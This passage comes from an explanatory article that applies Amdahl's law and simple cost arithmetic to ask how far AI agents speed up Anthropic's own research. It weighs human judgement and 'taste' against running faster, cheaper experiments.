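where *f* is the share of the original work that stays at human speed and *s* is the speed-up of the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which a researcher spends 5 deciding what to do and 95 doing it. If agents do the 95 hours of work ten times faster, it takes 9.5 hours. The project now takes 14.5 hours, which is 6.9 times as fast. If the agents' work took no time at all, the 5 hours of decisions would remain, so the gain can never exceed 20.

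| Share of work at human speed | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the 100-hour project, deciding what to do rose from 5% of the time to 34% (5 of 14.5 hours). Even so, doubling the speed of the agents' work again would save more time (4.75 hours) than halving the time spent on decisions (2.5 hours). Decisions take up most of the project only once the agents work more than 19 times as fast as people. If decisions had been 20% of the original work, they would take up most of the time once the agents were more than 4 times as fast. Whether judgement is the bottleneck therefore depends on *f*, which no company has published.

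METR's findings allow a rough guess at the share of work that has not sped up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast. If both figures were exact and measured the same thing, Amdahl's law would give *f* = 5/11, so about 45% of the work would still be done at its old speed.

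Neither condition is likely to hold. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, as Anthropic noted about an earlier poll in which the median employee reported a fourfold gain. Each further improvement to a model may also take more work than the last, so 12 times the output could produce less than 12 times the progress. And much of the slow 45% could be time spent waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, rather than judgement.

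At Anthropic, human review became a new bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, because people could not review it fast enough. Employees working with Claude have also produced far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Deciding which ideas to drop calls for judgement more directly than clearing the review backlog does, since the backlog is partly due to a shortage of reviewers' time.

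Amdahl's law accounts for the time those decisions take but not their quality. A researcher who spends 5 hours choosing the wrong project also wastes the agents' 9.5 hours. The law also assumes that the list of work is fixed, but people with fast agents take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Such work increases output without necessarily advancing the main research.

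### Can more experiments replace taste?

Anthropic argues that progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets the results, rather than on choosing problems. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says Claude is already good at this.

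An agent can make up for poorer judgement by testing ideas faster. Suppose a researcher picks directions with a 30% chance of success and takes ten days to test each one, which gives a success every 33 days on average. An agent that picks directions with a 10% chance of success but tests one a day has a success every ten days on average.

Now suppose that each test uses $10,000 of computing. The researcher spends about $33,000 per success and the agent $100,000. A company with a fixed number of chips would get three times as many successes from the researcher's choices. Taste is therefore worth most when experiments are expensive, as in training large models, and least when they are cheap, as in timing a short program.

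Poor choices also make results harder to trust. If 5% of the directions that don't work appear to succeed by chance, about 10% of the researcher's apparent successes will be false, compared with 31% of the agent's. Somebody has to identify the false ones, and Anthropic says that deciding which results to trust is one of the abilities in which people still have an advantage.

Anthropic also argues that taste may be an ordinary skill, which models lack for a time and then acquire. It cites skills that models once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny and working out what other people believe. The improvement in the replay test fits this prediction, although the judge's hindsight makes the result hard to interpret. But models may have much less to learn from when acquiring taste, because a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, while developers can collect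 many jokes with explanations and check a model's answer within seconds. This problem would be smaller if taste in small, quick experiments carried over to large ones.

Anthropic describes one possible future in which the judgement that separates a competent researcher from a great one cannot come from more computing power and data, and progress slows until someone finds a new approach. It considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving so far. That reasoning is weakest for the choice of goals, for which Anthropic has published no measurement. Even in that future, Anthropic expects research to keep accelerating, because each person would direct far more work than before.
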